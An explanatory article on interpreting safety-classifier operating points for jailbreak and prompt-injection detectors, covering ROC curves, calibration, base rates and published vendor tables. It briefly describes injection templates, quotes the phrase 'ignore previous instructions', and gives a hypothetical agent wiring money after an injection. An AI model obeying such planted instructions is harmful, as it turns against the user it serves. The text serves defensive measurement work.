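# Published operating points for safety classifiers: how to read, compare and report detection and false-positive rates across thresholds

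## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail or detector, is a model that reads a text and returns a score, which is higher the more the text looks like an attack or harmful content. The deployer, the organisation that puts the classifier in front of its own users or agents, picks a threshold, and the software flags every text that scores at or above it. Some harmless texts score high and some attacks score low, so almost any threshold produces both false alarms and missed attacks. Vendors, laboratories and researchers publish the rates of both errors at one or more thresholds, and deployers rely on these rates to choose a tool and set its threshold.

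Many of the published figures are for classifiers that detect two kinds of attack on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to bypass a model's safety training. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material the model processes, such as a web page or an email, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the application's. Other classifiers detect harmful content, whoever wrote it.

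A classifier can screen the user's prompt, a document that the system retrieves, the output of a tool called by an agent (an LLM that takes actions such as searching a mailbox), or the model's reply. How strict it should be depends on which of these it screens. Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M*, the card for an open classifier from 2024, recommends filtering only explicit jailbreaks out of users' dialogue, because users need freedom in how they phrase things, and using a stricter filter for third-party data, where nobody expects commands. Not every classifier can screen all four. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2*, the successor to Meta's classifier screens prompt text and cannot judge replies.

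A flag can trigger a block, a warning to the user, or human review. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, describes the usual arrangement for agents: the classifier screens each tool output before the agent reads it, and on a flag the system either drops the output or stops the task and asks a person. Either way, a false alarm makes the user's task fail. In Liu's running example, the detector PIGuard gives a score of 1.00 to "Password updated.", a tool's confirmation of a password change. A softer policy, which *UniGuard* (2026) tests, lets the classifier act alone only when its confidence is high and sends the remaining texts to a person or a stronger model. A needless referral then takes up a reviewer's time but does not make the task fail.

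### Twenty texts and two thresholds

Suppose a deployer collects ten attacks and ten harmless texts, and a classifier gives them these (fictional) scores:

| | Scores, highest first |
|---|---|
| Ten attacks | 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.85, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.42, 0.17 |
| Ten harmless texts | 0.87, 0.63, 0.55, 0.38, 0.29, 0.21, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05, 0.02 |

The harmless text that scored 0.87 might be a student's question about how prompt injection works. That would make it a hard benign text, meaning a harmless text that resembles an attack. The attack that scored 0.17 might be a polite request buried in a product review.

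At a threshold of 0.50, the classifier flags eight attacks and three harmless texts. At 0.80, it flags five attacks and one harmless text. Four measures follow from these counts.

- The **detection rate** is the share of attacks that the classifier flags. Other authors call it recall or true-positive rate (TPR).
- The **false-positive rate** (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that it flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged texts that are attacks.
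- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate: 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate). It stays low if either of them is low.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8/10 = 80% | 3/10 = 30% | 8/11 = 73% | 0.76 |
| 0.80 | 5/10 = 50% | 1/10 = 10% | 5/6 = 83% | 0.63 |

An operating point is the detection rate and the false-positive rate at one threshold on stated data. Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of all traffic that is attacks. Prevalence is 50% in the example but usually far lower in live traffic, and precision drops with it. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found this drop for two detectors that ranked attacks almost perfectly.

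Raising the threshold can only remove flags, some from harmless texts and some from attacks, so fewer false alarms generally mean more misses. Moving from 0.50 to 0.80 here results in two fewer false alarms and three more misses. F1 is higher at 0.50, but it doesn't account for how much harm a false alarm does. A deployer whose users lose a task at every false alarm could reasonably prefer 0.80.

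The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots every possible operating point, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. The threshold of 0.50 lies at 30% across and 80% up, and the threshold of 0.80 lies at 10% across and 50% up. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is above 0.98 and the classifier flags nothing. As the threshold drops past each score, the point moves up by a tenth if the text is an attack and right by a tenth if it is harmless, until the classifier flags everything and the point reaches the top right corner. A perfect classifier's curve would go straight up the left edge before moving right, while random scores would produce a curve that follows the diagonal.

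The staircase also shows that 0.80 is a worse threshold than 0.65 on these twenty texts. Both flag one harmless text, but 0.65 catches seven attacks and 0.80 catches only five. With only ten harmless texts, though, the false-positive rate moves in steps of ten percentage points. A larger sample would probably include a few harmless texts that score between 0.65 and 0.80, and the lower threshold would then have a higher false-positive rate.

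AUROC is the area under this curve, 0.86 in the example. It is easier to work with as the probability that a random attack scores above a random harmless text, with ties counting as half. Ten attacks and ten harmless texts form 100 pairs, and the attack has the higher score in 86 of them. The attack at 0.17 scores below six harmless texts, the one at 0.42 below three, the one at 0.58 below two, and those at 0.66, 0.74 and 0.85 below only the student's question. This count doesn't depend on a threshold, so moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 changes every figure in the table above but leaves the AUROC at 0.86.

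### Why a score of 0.85 need not mean an 85% chance of attack

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score in the example preserves that order, so the ROC curve and the AUROC do not change. However, a score of 0.85 becomes 0.72, and a threshold of 0.50 now flags six attacks and one harmless text instead of eight attacks and three harmless texts. Since both versions rank the texts identically, good ranking cannot show that either set of scores is a set of probabilities.

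A classifier's scores can be read as probabilities only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 85% of the texts scoring 0.85 are attacks. Many guard models have no mechanism that ensures this. They are LLMs that answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", and the score comes from the model's raw outputs for those words, rescaled to add up to one. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine such models on twelve benchmarks. The study grouped verdicts into bands by confidence, compared the average confidence in each band with the share of verdicts that were correct, and averaged the gaps. The lowest average gap was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for replies (MD-Judge), and a gap above 10% is usually considered poor calibration. Several models expressed 90% to 100% confidence in most of their verdicts.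 Even a model with accurate verdicts could be poorly calibrated. On one set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% with a calibration gap of 34.9%.

Newer models show the same split between classification performance and reliable confidence. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counts WildGuard and the more recent Qwen3Guard among the strongest classifiers it compares, but finds their confidence less reliable than that of its own model.

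A deployer can use uncalibrated scores, because setting a threshold requires only that attacks tend to score higher than benign inputs. Scores clustered near zero and one are a worse problem, because they leave almost no room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict and found that 99.8% of its scores were practically zero or one. With false positives limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its detection rate. A guard that outputs only the label had a calibration gap of 4.3%, which a single correction factor cut to 1.5%, so both problems are avoidable.

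### From accuracy and F1 to detection at a low false-positive rate

Accuracy, the share of all texts that a classifier gets right, is the most familiar summary, but it is of little use when attacks are rare. If one text in a thousand is an attack, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

F1 avoids that problem but describes a single threshold, often a default of 0.5. In the twenty-text example, F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.63 although the classifier had not changed. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) concludes that F1 at a fixed threshold measures where the threshold sits, not how well the classifier detects. Its example is a detector that slides a window along a document and flags the whole document if it flags any window, so a false-positive rate of p per window grows to 1 − (1 − p)^N over N windows. With p at 1% and the 402 windows of a 2,000-word document, the formula gives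 98%. The real figure is probably lower, because the formula treats each window's error as independent, which is doubtful when a new window starts about every five words. But false positives did climb with document length at the fixed threshold, while AUROC stayed high.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but it averages over the whole curve, including false-positive rates that no deployer would accept, so it can be a poor guide to detection at a strict threshold. The alternative is to fix a low false-positive rate and report the detection rate there. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) had already argued for this in privacy research. It studied attacks that try to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data, and urged researchers to report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate such as 0.1% or 0.001%. It found that one existing attack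 identified no training records at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

The early example for prompt injection is *PromptShield* (January 2025), which presents a benchmark and a detector. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues observed that harmless traffic vastly outweighs attacks, especially for a model provider who screens chatbot conversations along with everything else, so they built the benchmark from two kinds of text. Conversational data, from chatbot logs and similar sources, counts as free of injections because users have little reason to attack themselves. Application-structured data, which joins an application's own instructions to outside material, comes in harmless and attacked versions. Many of the attacked versions follow one of four templates, which append a new instruction, tell the model to ignore the old one, fake a completed answer and then give a new task, or combine these tricks.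 Each template is an attack family, meaning a group of attacks made by the same method. A test set's attack mix is the share of each family in it.

Jacob and colleagues trained their main detector, based on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, on 20,000 texts and tested it on about 24,000 from other datasets. For each detector, they traced the ROC curve and searched for thresholds that brought the false-positive rate close to four targets. They believed they were the first to propose this method for prompt injection.

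| Detector | Detection at 1% FPR | at 0.5% | at 0.1% | at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| InjecGuard | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Prompt Guard 1 (Meta) | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |

PromptShield had a near-perfect AUROC of 0.998 but missed more than half of the attacks at the strictest false-positive target. Meta's Prompt Guard 1 is an example of a classifier with uncalibrated scores. At the default threshold of 0.5, it caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of harmless texts, a rate that Jacob and colleagues doubted any provider would tolerate. At a threshold of 0.999, it still flagged 1.8% of harmless texts, and reducing that to about 1% required a threshold of 0.99988.

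PromptShield's lead should be discounted somewhat because its training data came from the same benchmark design as the test. Both contained the same four attack families, although the wording that introduces the injected instruction differed. The rival detectors had no such training. Jacob and colleagues also set the thresholds on the evaluation texts, and acknowledged that they should have used their validation data. A deployer normally sets the threshold on a calibration set, a separate collection of harmless texts, and then finds out the realised false-positive rate, which is the rate that fixed threshold produces on other data. The result in the last column is also fragile because its threshold depended on at most twelve harmless texts (0.05% of 24,000).

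Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* lists recall at a 1% false-positive rate next to AUROC. On a private benchmark, recall was 97.5% for the new model and 21.2% for Prompt Guard 1. Jacob and colleagues measured 12.8% for Prompt Guard 1 at the same false-positive rate, and say that Meta had earlier reported 71%. All three figures for Prompt Guard 1 can be correct, because an operating point describes a classifier on particular data.

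By 2026, research on attack detection commonly used low false-positive rates, but researchers had not settled on one. Liu uses 1% because a classifier screening every tool output receives far more harmless outputs than injected ones. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports 1%, 5% and 10% beside AUROC and a variant of F1. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) treats 1% as the deployment setting and keeps 5% for comparison with earlier work. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injected web pages, still uses the older measures of precision, recall, F1 and accuracy alongside the false-positive rate. Mozilla.ai's page on *Prompt Guard 2* gives an F1 of 0.24 on one dataset, a false-positive rate of 3.2% on another and a recall of 97% on a third. An F1 of 0.24 means that precision or recall was below 25% on that dataset, but it does not show whether the classifier missed most of the attacks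 or whether most of the texts it flagged were harmless.

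## Reading a published table and converting it into expected alerts

Some published tables list both rates at a few named thresholds. Others fix a detection rate or a false-positive rate in advance and report the other rate, often without naming the threshold. A deployer wants to know how many alerts the traffic will produce and how many of them will be real. A short calculation gives both numbers, but it also requires the prevalence of attacks.

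### Rates at named thresholds

NeuralTrust, a company that builds guardrail models, ran its jailbreak detector in July 2026 on 10,800 jailbreaks and 10,800 harmless prompts, spread over nine languages and five industries. It published these rows:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 91.2% | 2.1% | 97.8% | 0.944 |
| 0.85 | 92.0% | 2.3% | 97.6% | 0.947 |
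| 0.65 | 92.5% | 2.7% | 97.2% | 0.948 |

This is the easiest format to use, because the deployer can enter 0.85 in the software and know which measured rates apply. The label "strict" can be confusing, however. NeuralTrust uses it for 0.95, where the detector flags only texts it scores very high, while other authors call a filter strict when it flags more.

The three rows are nearly identical because few prompts score between 0.65 and 0.95. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.65 flags only another 1.3% of the attacks and 0.6% of the harmless prompts, or roughly 140 attacks and 65 harmless prompts. About 7.5% of the attacks score below 0.65, and about 227 harmless prompts score 0.95 or more. A deployer who finds a false-positive rate of 2.1% too high would have to set the threshold above 0.95, as Jacob and colleagues did with Prompt Guard 1, but the table has no rows for thresholds that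 high.

NeuralTrust's detector for injections in documents and tool outputs is a more extreme case. At a threshold of 0.95, it catches 99.4% of attacks and flags 0.5% of harmless texts. At both 0.85 and 0.65, the rates are 99.8% and 0.6%, and the company reports the same rates for the default threshold of 0.5. It attributes this to scores clustering near zero and one, which makes the decisions at 0.85 and 0.65 the same. The three rows therefore contain only two operating points, which barely differ. Lowering the threshold has a larger effect on the company's toxicity detector, where going from 0.95 to 0.65 raises detection from 88.6% to 94.5% and false positives from 1.5% to 3.4%.

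Each headline rate is also an average. The jailbreak detector's 2.3% false-positive rate at 0.85 is the mean of five rates: 0.6% on airline prompts, 1.2% on generic ones, 1.9% in banking, 2.1% in telecoms and 5.7% in energy. An electricity supplier should start its planning from 5.7%, which gives more than twice as many expected false alarms as 2.3%. Detection also varied by attack type, from 99% for prompts that order the model to override its instructions to 75% for fragmentary, template-style payloads.

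### From rates to alerts

The precision column shows the share of flagged prompts that are jailbreaks, but it applies to a deployer's traffic only if half of the prompts in that traffic are jailbreaks.

To see why, take N texts and call the prevalence π, the detection rate d and the false-positive rate f. The traffic contains Nπ attacks, of which the classifier flags Nπd. It also contains N(1 − π) harmless texts, of which the classifier flags N(1 − π)f. Precision is the flagged attacks divided by everything flagged, and N cancels:

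precision = πd ÷ (πd + (1 − π)f)

In a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts, π cancels too, leaving d ÷ (d + f). At a threshold of 0.85 this is 0.920 ÷ 0.943, or 97.6%, which matches the published figure, so the column gives no information beyond the two rates beside it.

NeuralTrust's breakdown by attack family shows that precision falls as attacks get rarer. The company compared the attacks in each of eight families with the same whole pool of harmless prompts, using the same detector and threshold as before. Instruction overrides had a detection rate of 99% but an F1 of only 0.91, which implies a precision of about 84%. The figures fit families of equal size, about 1,350 attacks each. With so few attacks, the same 248 or so false alarms make up a much larger share of the alerts.

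Real traffic goes much further in that direction. Suppose a deployer receives one million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks, and the published rates hold:

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 912 | 88 | 20,979 | 4.2% |
| 0.85 | 920 | 80 | 22,977 | 3.9% |
| 0.65 | 925 | 75 | 26,973 | 3.3% |

At 0.85, about one alert in 26 is real. A person would need about 400 hours to review all 23,897 alerts at one minute each. If the software instead blocks flagged requests without review, nearly 23,000 harmless requests fail.

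A quicker way to do this in one's head is to divide the detection rate by the false-positive rate, which gives the factor by which a flag raises the odds of an attack. At a threshold of 0.85, the factor is 0.920 ÷ 0.023 = 40. Odds of 1 to 999 before the check become 40 to 999 after a flag, so again 3.9% of alerts are real. Most alerts are false despite the factor of 40 because attacks are so rare. For half of the alerts to be real, attacks would have to make up about 2.4% of the traffic.

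In the same table, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.65 catches 13 more attacks and adds 5,994 false alarms, or 461 for each extra attack. Most of the added false alarms come from the step from 0.85 to 0.65, which adds about 800 per extra attack, compared with about 250 for the step from 0.95 to 0.85. These ratios are rough because the published rates have only three decimals, and rounding alone could put the 461 anywhere between about 360 and 580. The table still supports an estimate of hundreds of false alarms per extra attack. Whether catching more attacks justifies that many false alarms depends on how much harm a missed attack does.

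F1 on the balanced test set is misleading for choosing a threshold here, because the order of the thresholds reverses when attacks are rare. On the balanced set, F1 is highest at 0.65. Recalculated for one attack in a thousand, it is 0.080 at 0.95, 0.074 at 0.85 and 0.064 at 0.65.

A deployer rarely knows the prevalence, so it helps to run the calculation for several values. These are the results per million requests at a threshold of 0.85:

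| Attacks per million | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 460,000 | 11,500 | 97.6% |
| 100,000 | 92,000 | 20,700 | 81.6% |
| 10,000 | 9,200 | 22,770 | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 920 | 22,977 | 3.9% |
| 100 | 92 | 22,998 | 0.4% |

When attacks make up less than about 1% of traffic, the number of false alarms is roughly the false-positive rate times the traffic, and it hardly changes as attacks become rarer. A deployer can therefore forecast false alarms without knowing the prevalence of attacks, provided the false-positive rate holds, but precision still depends heavily on prevalence.

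The false-positive rates in NeuralTrust's comparison with its competitors differ, although the company describes them as "matched". It reports that its jailbreak detector's detection rate is 18 percentage points higher than that of AWS Bedrock Guardrails and 59 points higher than that of Azure's Prompt Shields. In its table, its own detector has a false-positive rate of 2.3%, while Bedrock at its most permissive setting and Prompt Shields both have 0.000, which after rounding means that each flagged at most five of the 10,800 harmless prompts. In a million requests that include 1,000 attacks, Bedrock at that setting would catch 741 attacks and raise fewer than 500 false alarms, so at least 60% of its alerts would be real. NeuralTrust's detector would catch 179 more attacks and raise over 22,000 more false alarms.

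An exact match may have been impossible, because Bedrock returns only four confidence levels and Prompt Shields returns only yes or no. NeuralTrust mentions both limits and concedes that it built the test to its own definitions. Even so, a reader who saw only the detection column would misjudge how these products differ.

### Precision at a fixed detection rate

OpenAI publishes its results in another format. OpenAI Guardrails is a software package of checks for LLM applications, and its prompt-injection check asks an LLM whether an agent's tool calls, and the data that come back, fit what the user wanted. If a user asks for the weather and the agent tries to wire money, the check should flag the call. The LLM returns a confidence between 0 and 1 that the action is out of line, and the deployer sets the threshold. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* gives results for six models on 1,000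 synthetic agent conversations, half of them containing a misaligned action. Four of the six rows are:

| Model | AUROC | Precision at 80% detection | at 90% | at 95% | Detection at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 0.9997 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| gpt-5-nano | 0.9987 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 0.9930 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.9431 | 98.2% | 84.5% | 69.5% | 0.0% |

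For the column headed 80%, OpenAI looks for a threshold at which the model catches 80% of the attacks and reports the precision there, but not the threshold or the false-positive rate. In the last column, it fixes the false-positive rate and reports the detection rate, again without the threshold. The package's sample configuration sets the threshold to 0.7, but a deployer cannot tell from the table which rates to expect at that setting.

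The false-positive rate can at least be recovered by turning the precision formula around. With P for precision:

f = d × π ÷ (1 − π) × (1 − P) ÷ P

Half of the conversations are attacks, so the middle factor is 1. For gpt-4.1-nano, the weakest model in the table, a precision of 98.2% at 80% detection means a false-positive rate of about 1.5%, which is seven or eight of the 500 harmless conversations. At 90% detection the rate is about 17%. At 95% it is about 42%, which is too high to be tolerable, although someone skimming the table might accept the corresponding precision of 69.5%.

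A newer version of OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* shows how much the mix of the test set can raise precision. This benchmark has 1,486 attacks and only 97 harmless samples, so a classifier that flagged everything would have a precision of 94%. gpt-5-mini scores 0.9951 in all three precision columns, which the formula converts to a false-positive rate of about 7%, or seven of the 97 harmless samples. In the example with 1,000 attacks per million, that rate would produce about 72,000 false alarms, and only about 1.3% of the alerts would be real. This forecast is uncertain because it is based on just seven misclassified texts, but so is the 0.9951.

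### How an AUROC of 0.94 goes with no detection at 1%

The last cell for gpt-4.1-nano, a detection rate of zero at a 1% false-positive rate, looks like a misprint. The model catches at least 80% of attacks at a false-positive rate of about 1.5%, and it ranks an attack above a harmless conversation 94% of the time.

The two figures are compatible because AUROC is the area under the whole ROC curve, and the part of the curve below a false-positive rate of 1% is only 0.01 wide, so it can add at most 0.01 to that area. Connecting the operating points recovered above with straight lines gives an area of about 0.94, close to the published value.

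Tied scores are the most likely reason the curve is empty in the strip and then rises sharply. An LLM that writes out its confidence tends to reuse a few round values. Suppose gpt-4.1-nano gave exactly 1.0 to 430 attacks and eight harmless conversations. A threshold of 1.0 would flag all 438, with a false-positive rate of 1.6%, and anything higher would flag nothing. The best detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1% or less would then be zero, even though the model had ranked most of the attacks correctly.

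OpenAI's documentation is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it. It describes the score as a confidence from "LLM-based analysis" and shows 0.1 as an example for a harmless call, but does not give the distribution of scores. The same zero would appear if six or more harmless conversations scored above every attack, for instance because someone had mislabelled them. Mislabelled texts can be corrected, whereas tied scores need a different scoring method.

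In the newer benchmark, three of the four models, including the default gpt-4.1-mini, have a detection rate of 0.0000 at a 1% false-positive rate. This is partly because the benchmark has only 97 harmless samples. One false alarm is a rate of 1.03%, so the 1% column allows none, and a single harmless sample that ties with the highest-scoring attacks is enough to produce a zero. The zero for gpt-4.1-mini, which had 98.6% in the older table, is therefore weak evidence that the check got worse.

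Another result suggests that ties are not the full explanation. On OpenAI's test of 4,000 multi-turn conversations, half of them jailbreaks, gpt-5-mini has an AUROC of 0.813, a precision of 0.832 in all three columns and a detection rate of 0.000 at 1%. A precision of 0.832 with at least 95% of attacks caught means that the model flagged about a fifth of the harmless conversations. If all the flagged conversations had tied, the flagged attacks would still have outscored the other four fifths of the harmless ones, and the AUROC would have been at least 0.86. Since it was lower, some harmless conversations must have scored above attacks. My guess is that the model sometimes reported how sure it was of its verdict, so that a confident "harmless" came out as a high score.

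A deployer can check for ties. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* runs guardrail checks on the deployer's own labelled data and, in its benchmark mode, draws the ROC curve and writes a results file for each model. Long straight segments in the curve suggest ties. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) measures resolution by counting the distinct levels available to a threshold on the test data, after rounding to four decimals. Its central point is that this resolution is independent of how well the scores rank the texts. If an LLM uses only four confidence values, a deployer has at most four operating points to choose from, besides flagging nothing, even if the settings page allows finer adjustments to the threshold.

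That study also compares other ways of building a score. One uses the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its first word. Another asks the model ten sub-questions or ten rewordings of the question and combines the answers, which takes ten calls instead of one.

### A model card with one fixed point

Meta's card for Prompt Guard 2 reports detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%. The larger of the two models, with 86 million parameters, has the 97.5% detection rate mentioned earlier. The smaller, with 22 million, has a detection rate of 88.7% and takes about a fifth of the time. Their AUROCs on English texts are 0.998 and 0.995, respectively.

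For one million requests with 1,000 attacks, both models in these rows would raise 9,990 false alarms. The larger model would catch 975 attacks and the smaller 887, with precisions of 8.9% and 8.2%. Precision is almost useless for choosing between them because the false alarms far outnumber the attacks caught. The missed attacks differ much more, with 25 for the larger model and 113 for the smaller.

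Meta's card does not state the threshold that produced the 1% false-positive rate. Its sample code picks the more probable of the two labels, "benign" or "malicious", which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. A deployer who copies that code will run the model at a threshold for which the card reports no rates. The third-party figures from Mozilla.ai's *Prompt Guard 2*, including a false-positive rate of 3.2% on one dataset, were measured at the model's built-in cut-off. They do not contradict Meta's card, because they describe a different setting from Meta's 1% point and use different data.

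The card has a second table in a different format. Meta tested the models in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks while attackers plant injections, and fixed the loss of usefulness at 3%. At that loss, the larger model reduced attacks by 81.2%, the smaller by 78.4% and Prompt Guard 1 by 67.6%, while the best of three competing detectors reduced them by 22.2%. Fixing the loss of usefulness makes sense for agents because it measures failed tasks instead of flagged texts. But the loss depends on the tasks in the benchmark, and without a false-positive rate, readers can't convert the result into expected alerts for other traffic.

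| What the table reports | What the publisher fixed | What the deployer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Both rates at named thresholds (NeuralTrust) | The threshold | Prevalence |
| Precision at 80%, 90% or 95% detection (OpenAI) | The detection rate and the test set's prevalence | The threshold, real prevalence, and the false-positive rate (by the formula) |
| Detection at a 1% false-positive rate (Meta, OpenAI) | The false-positive rate | The threshold and prevalence |
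| Attack reduction at a 3% loss of usefulness (Meta) | The loss on one benchmark | The threshold, both rates and prevalence |
| AUROC | Nothing | An operating point |

### How rare attacks are

Computer security faced the problem of rare attacks long before LLMs. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, examined systems that search a computer network's logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring how common something is when interpreting a test for it. Axelsson illustrates it with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

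Axelsson then imagined a small installation with a few dozen workstations and users. It generates about 1,000,000 log records a day, with perhaps two attempted intrusions that each leave traces in about ten records, so the prevalence is 20 in a million. Even if an intrusion detection system caught every intrusion, it would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, that share drops only to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate limits what such a system can do much more than the detection rate does.

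The human side of his argument is less certain. He assumed a single security officer who also had other work, and judged that this person would soon learn to ignore the alarms if half of them were false. He had no experiments from computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most operators would lose faith in the alarms well before half were false. If this carries over to people who review a safety classifier's alerts, a precision of 3.9% is far too low for human review. To reach Axelsson's precision of two thirds with 1,000 attacks per million and a detection rate of 92%, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.046%, a fiftieth of the published 2.3%.

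Axelsson also noted the reverse effect. When attacks are rare, nearly everything that passes without an alarm is benign, however good or bad the detector is. In the million-request example, 99.99% of the texts that pass at 0.85 are harmless, but 99.9% were harmless before any screening, so the high percentage alone doesn't show that the detector works well.

The example assumes a prevalence of 1,000 per million. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the prevalence on web pages. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions". In a partly automated review of the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

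Their search is a real example of Axelsson's argument. The phrases matched 20,350 pages, of which 10,674 did not contain an injection. Many of these false matches were tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection, which are hard benign texts in the sense of the previous section. The false matches made up about nine in a million of all pages searched, a false-positive rate far lower than any vendor quoted here reports. Even so, fewer than half of the matched pages contained an injection.

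Eight per million is only a rough guide to how often an agent will meet an injection. It probably undercounts injections, because a search for known phrases misses those worded differently. It also includes injections that are not attacks on the user. About 81% came from the sites' own operators, and many in the wider collection were attempts to protect content from AI systems or to identify bots. Khodayari and colleagues found the confirmed pages on only 285 of 24.8 million hosts, so most agents will meet no injections, but an agent that visits one of these sites may meet them on many pages. A crawl also counts each address once, whereas real traffic concentrates on popular sites.

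Suppose, though, that the pages an agent reads resemble the crawl. NeuralTrust's detector for injected documents, with a detection rate of 99.8% and a false-positive rate of 0.6%, would catch all eight injected pages in a million and raise about 6,000 false alarms. Roughly one alert in 750 would be real. The company also reports no false positives on about 3,200 harmless texts from agents' activity, but that result is compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.1%, which would still produce more than 100 false alarms for every injected page.

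A count of web pages is of little use for estimating how often users try to jailbreak a chatbot, and the prevalence of attacks will differ between a public chatbot and a company's internal tool. A deployer cannot infer the prevalence from the number of alerts either. At a threshold of 0.85, NeuralTrust's jailbreak detector would flag 2.39% of requests with 1,000 attacks per million and 2.30% with none, so a slight error in the false-positive rate would hide the difference. Reviewing a random sample of the alerts by hand is more informative, because it provides an estimate of precision, which can be multiplied by the number of alerts to estimate how many attacks were caught.

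### Many checks in one session

Published rates usually apply to a single text, but a session can include many. An agent may read dozens of tool outputs during one task, and the classifier checks each of them. If every check has a false-positive rate f and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − (1 − f)^n, the same formula the previous section applied to windows in a long document. With a 1% false-positive rate and 50 checks per session, this chance is 39.5%, so the classifier would interrupt about two in five harmless sessions.

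At the 0.6% false-positive rate that NeuralTrust reports for its document detector, 26% of harmless sessions with 50 checks would still have at least one false alarm. By the same formula, keeping that share to 1% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.02% per check, well below the 1% at which Meta and OpenAI report detection.

Long inputs also need more than one check, because Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning each one. If the published 1% false-positive rate applies independently to each segment, about 9.6% of harmless ten-segment documents would set off at least one false alarm. To forecast alerts, a deployer therefore has to count segments and tool outputs, not user requests.

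The assumption of independence is questionable, however. With 50 checks at a 1% false-positive rate, sessions average 0.5 false alarms whether or not the errors are independent. If no session had more than one, 50% of sessions would be affected. If the false alarms all fell in the same few sessions, the share could be as low as 1%. Real errors probably cluster, since one user's documents tend to resemble each other. Most users would then see no false alarms, but a few would see so many that the system would hardly work for them. A common message can also cause false alarms for many users. PIGuard's score of 1.00 for "Password updated." would interrupt every session in which an agent changes a password. Replaying complete harmless sessions through the classifier and counting those with at least one flag would measure the share of affected sessions directly.

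## Checking whether the false-positive rate will hold on real users' traffic

The forecasts in the previous section assumed that a published false-positive rate would hold on the deployer's own traffic. That rate depends on the classifier, the threshold and the harmless texts in the test. A deployer can use the same classifier and threshold, but its users will write different texts. For example, Jacob and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 2.9% for Prompt Guard 1 at its default threshold. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) found that the same classifier flagged 73% of the harmless prompts from two other benchmarks, and 99% of harmless sentences containing words common in attacks. Some of the gap may come from how each team turned the model's output into a flag, but a deployer who had planned for 2.9% would have greatly underestimated the false positives on either set of texts.

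### How a threshold carries over to other texts

A vendor who wants a false-positive rate of 5% can set the threshold at a quantile of the calibration set, which here means the score that 95% of the harmless texts stay below. With 200 calibration prompts, the vendor sorts the scores and places the threshold so that exactly ten prompts reach it. Suppose a deployer then runs the classifier at that threshold on 200 harmless prompts from its own users, with these (fictional) results:

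| Score | Vendor's 200 calibration prompts | Deployer's 200 user prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or more | 2 | 12 |
| 0.60 to 0.79 | 8 | 22 |
| 0.40 to 0.59 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.20 to 0.39 | 44 | 50 |
| below 0.20 | 130 | 84 |

At a threshold of 0.60, the classifier flags ten of the vendor's prompts (5%) and 34 of the deployer's (17%). The vendor's 5% figure is correct for the calibration prompts. To get a 5% rate on its own prompts, the deployer would have to raise the threshold to slightly above 0.80, and the classifier would then miss every attack that scores between 0.60 and the new threshold.

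The threshold for a target false-positive rate α is the (1 − α) quantile of the scores on benign calibration texts. The rate on users' traffic will match the target only if the same share of benign traffic scores above that threshold, so a few unusual texts with high scores matter more than the average score.

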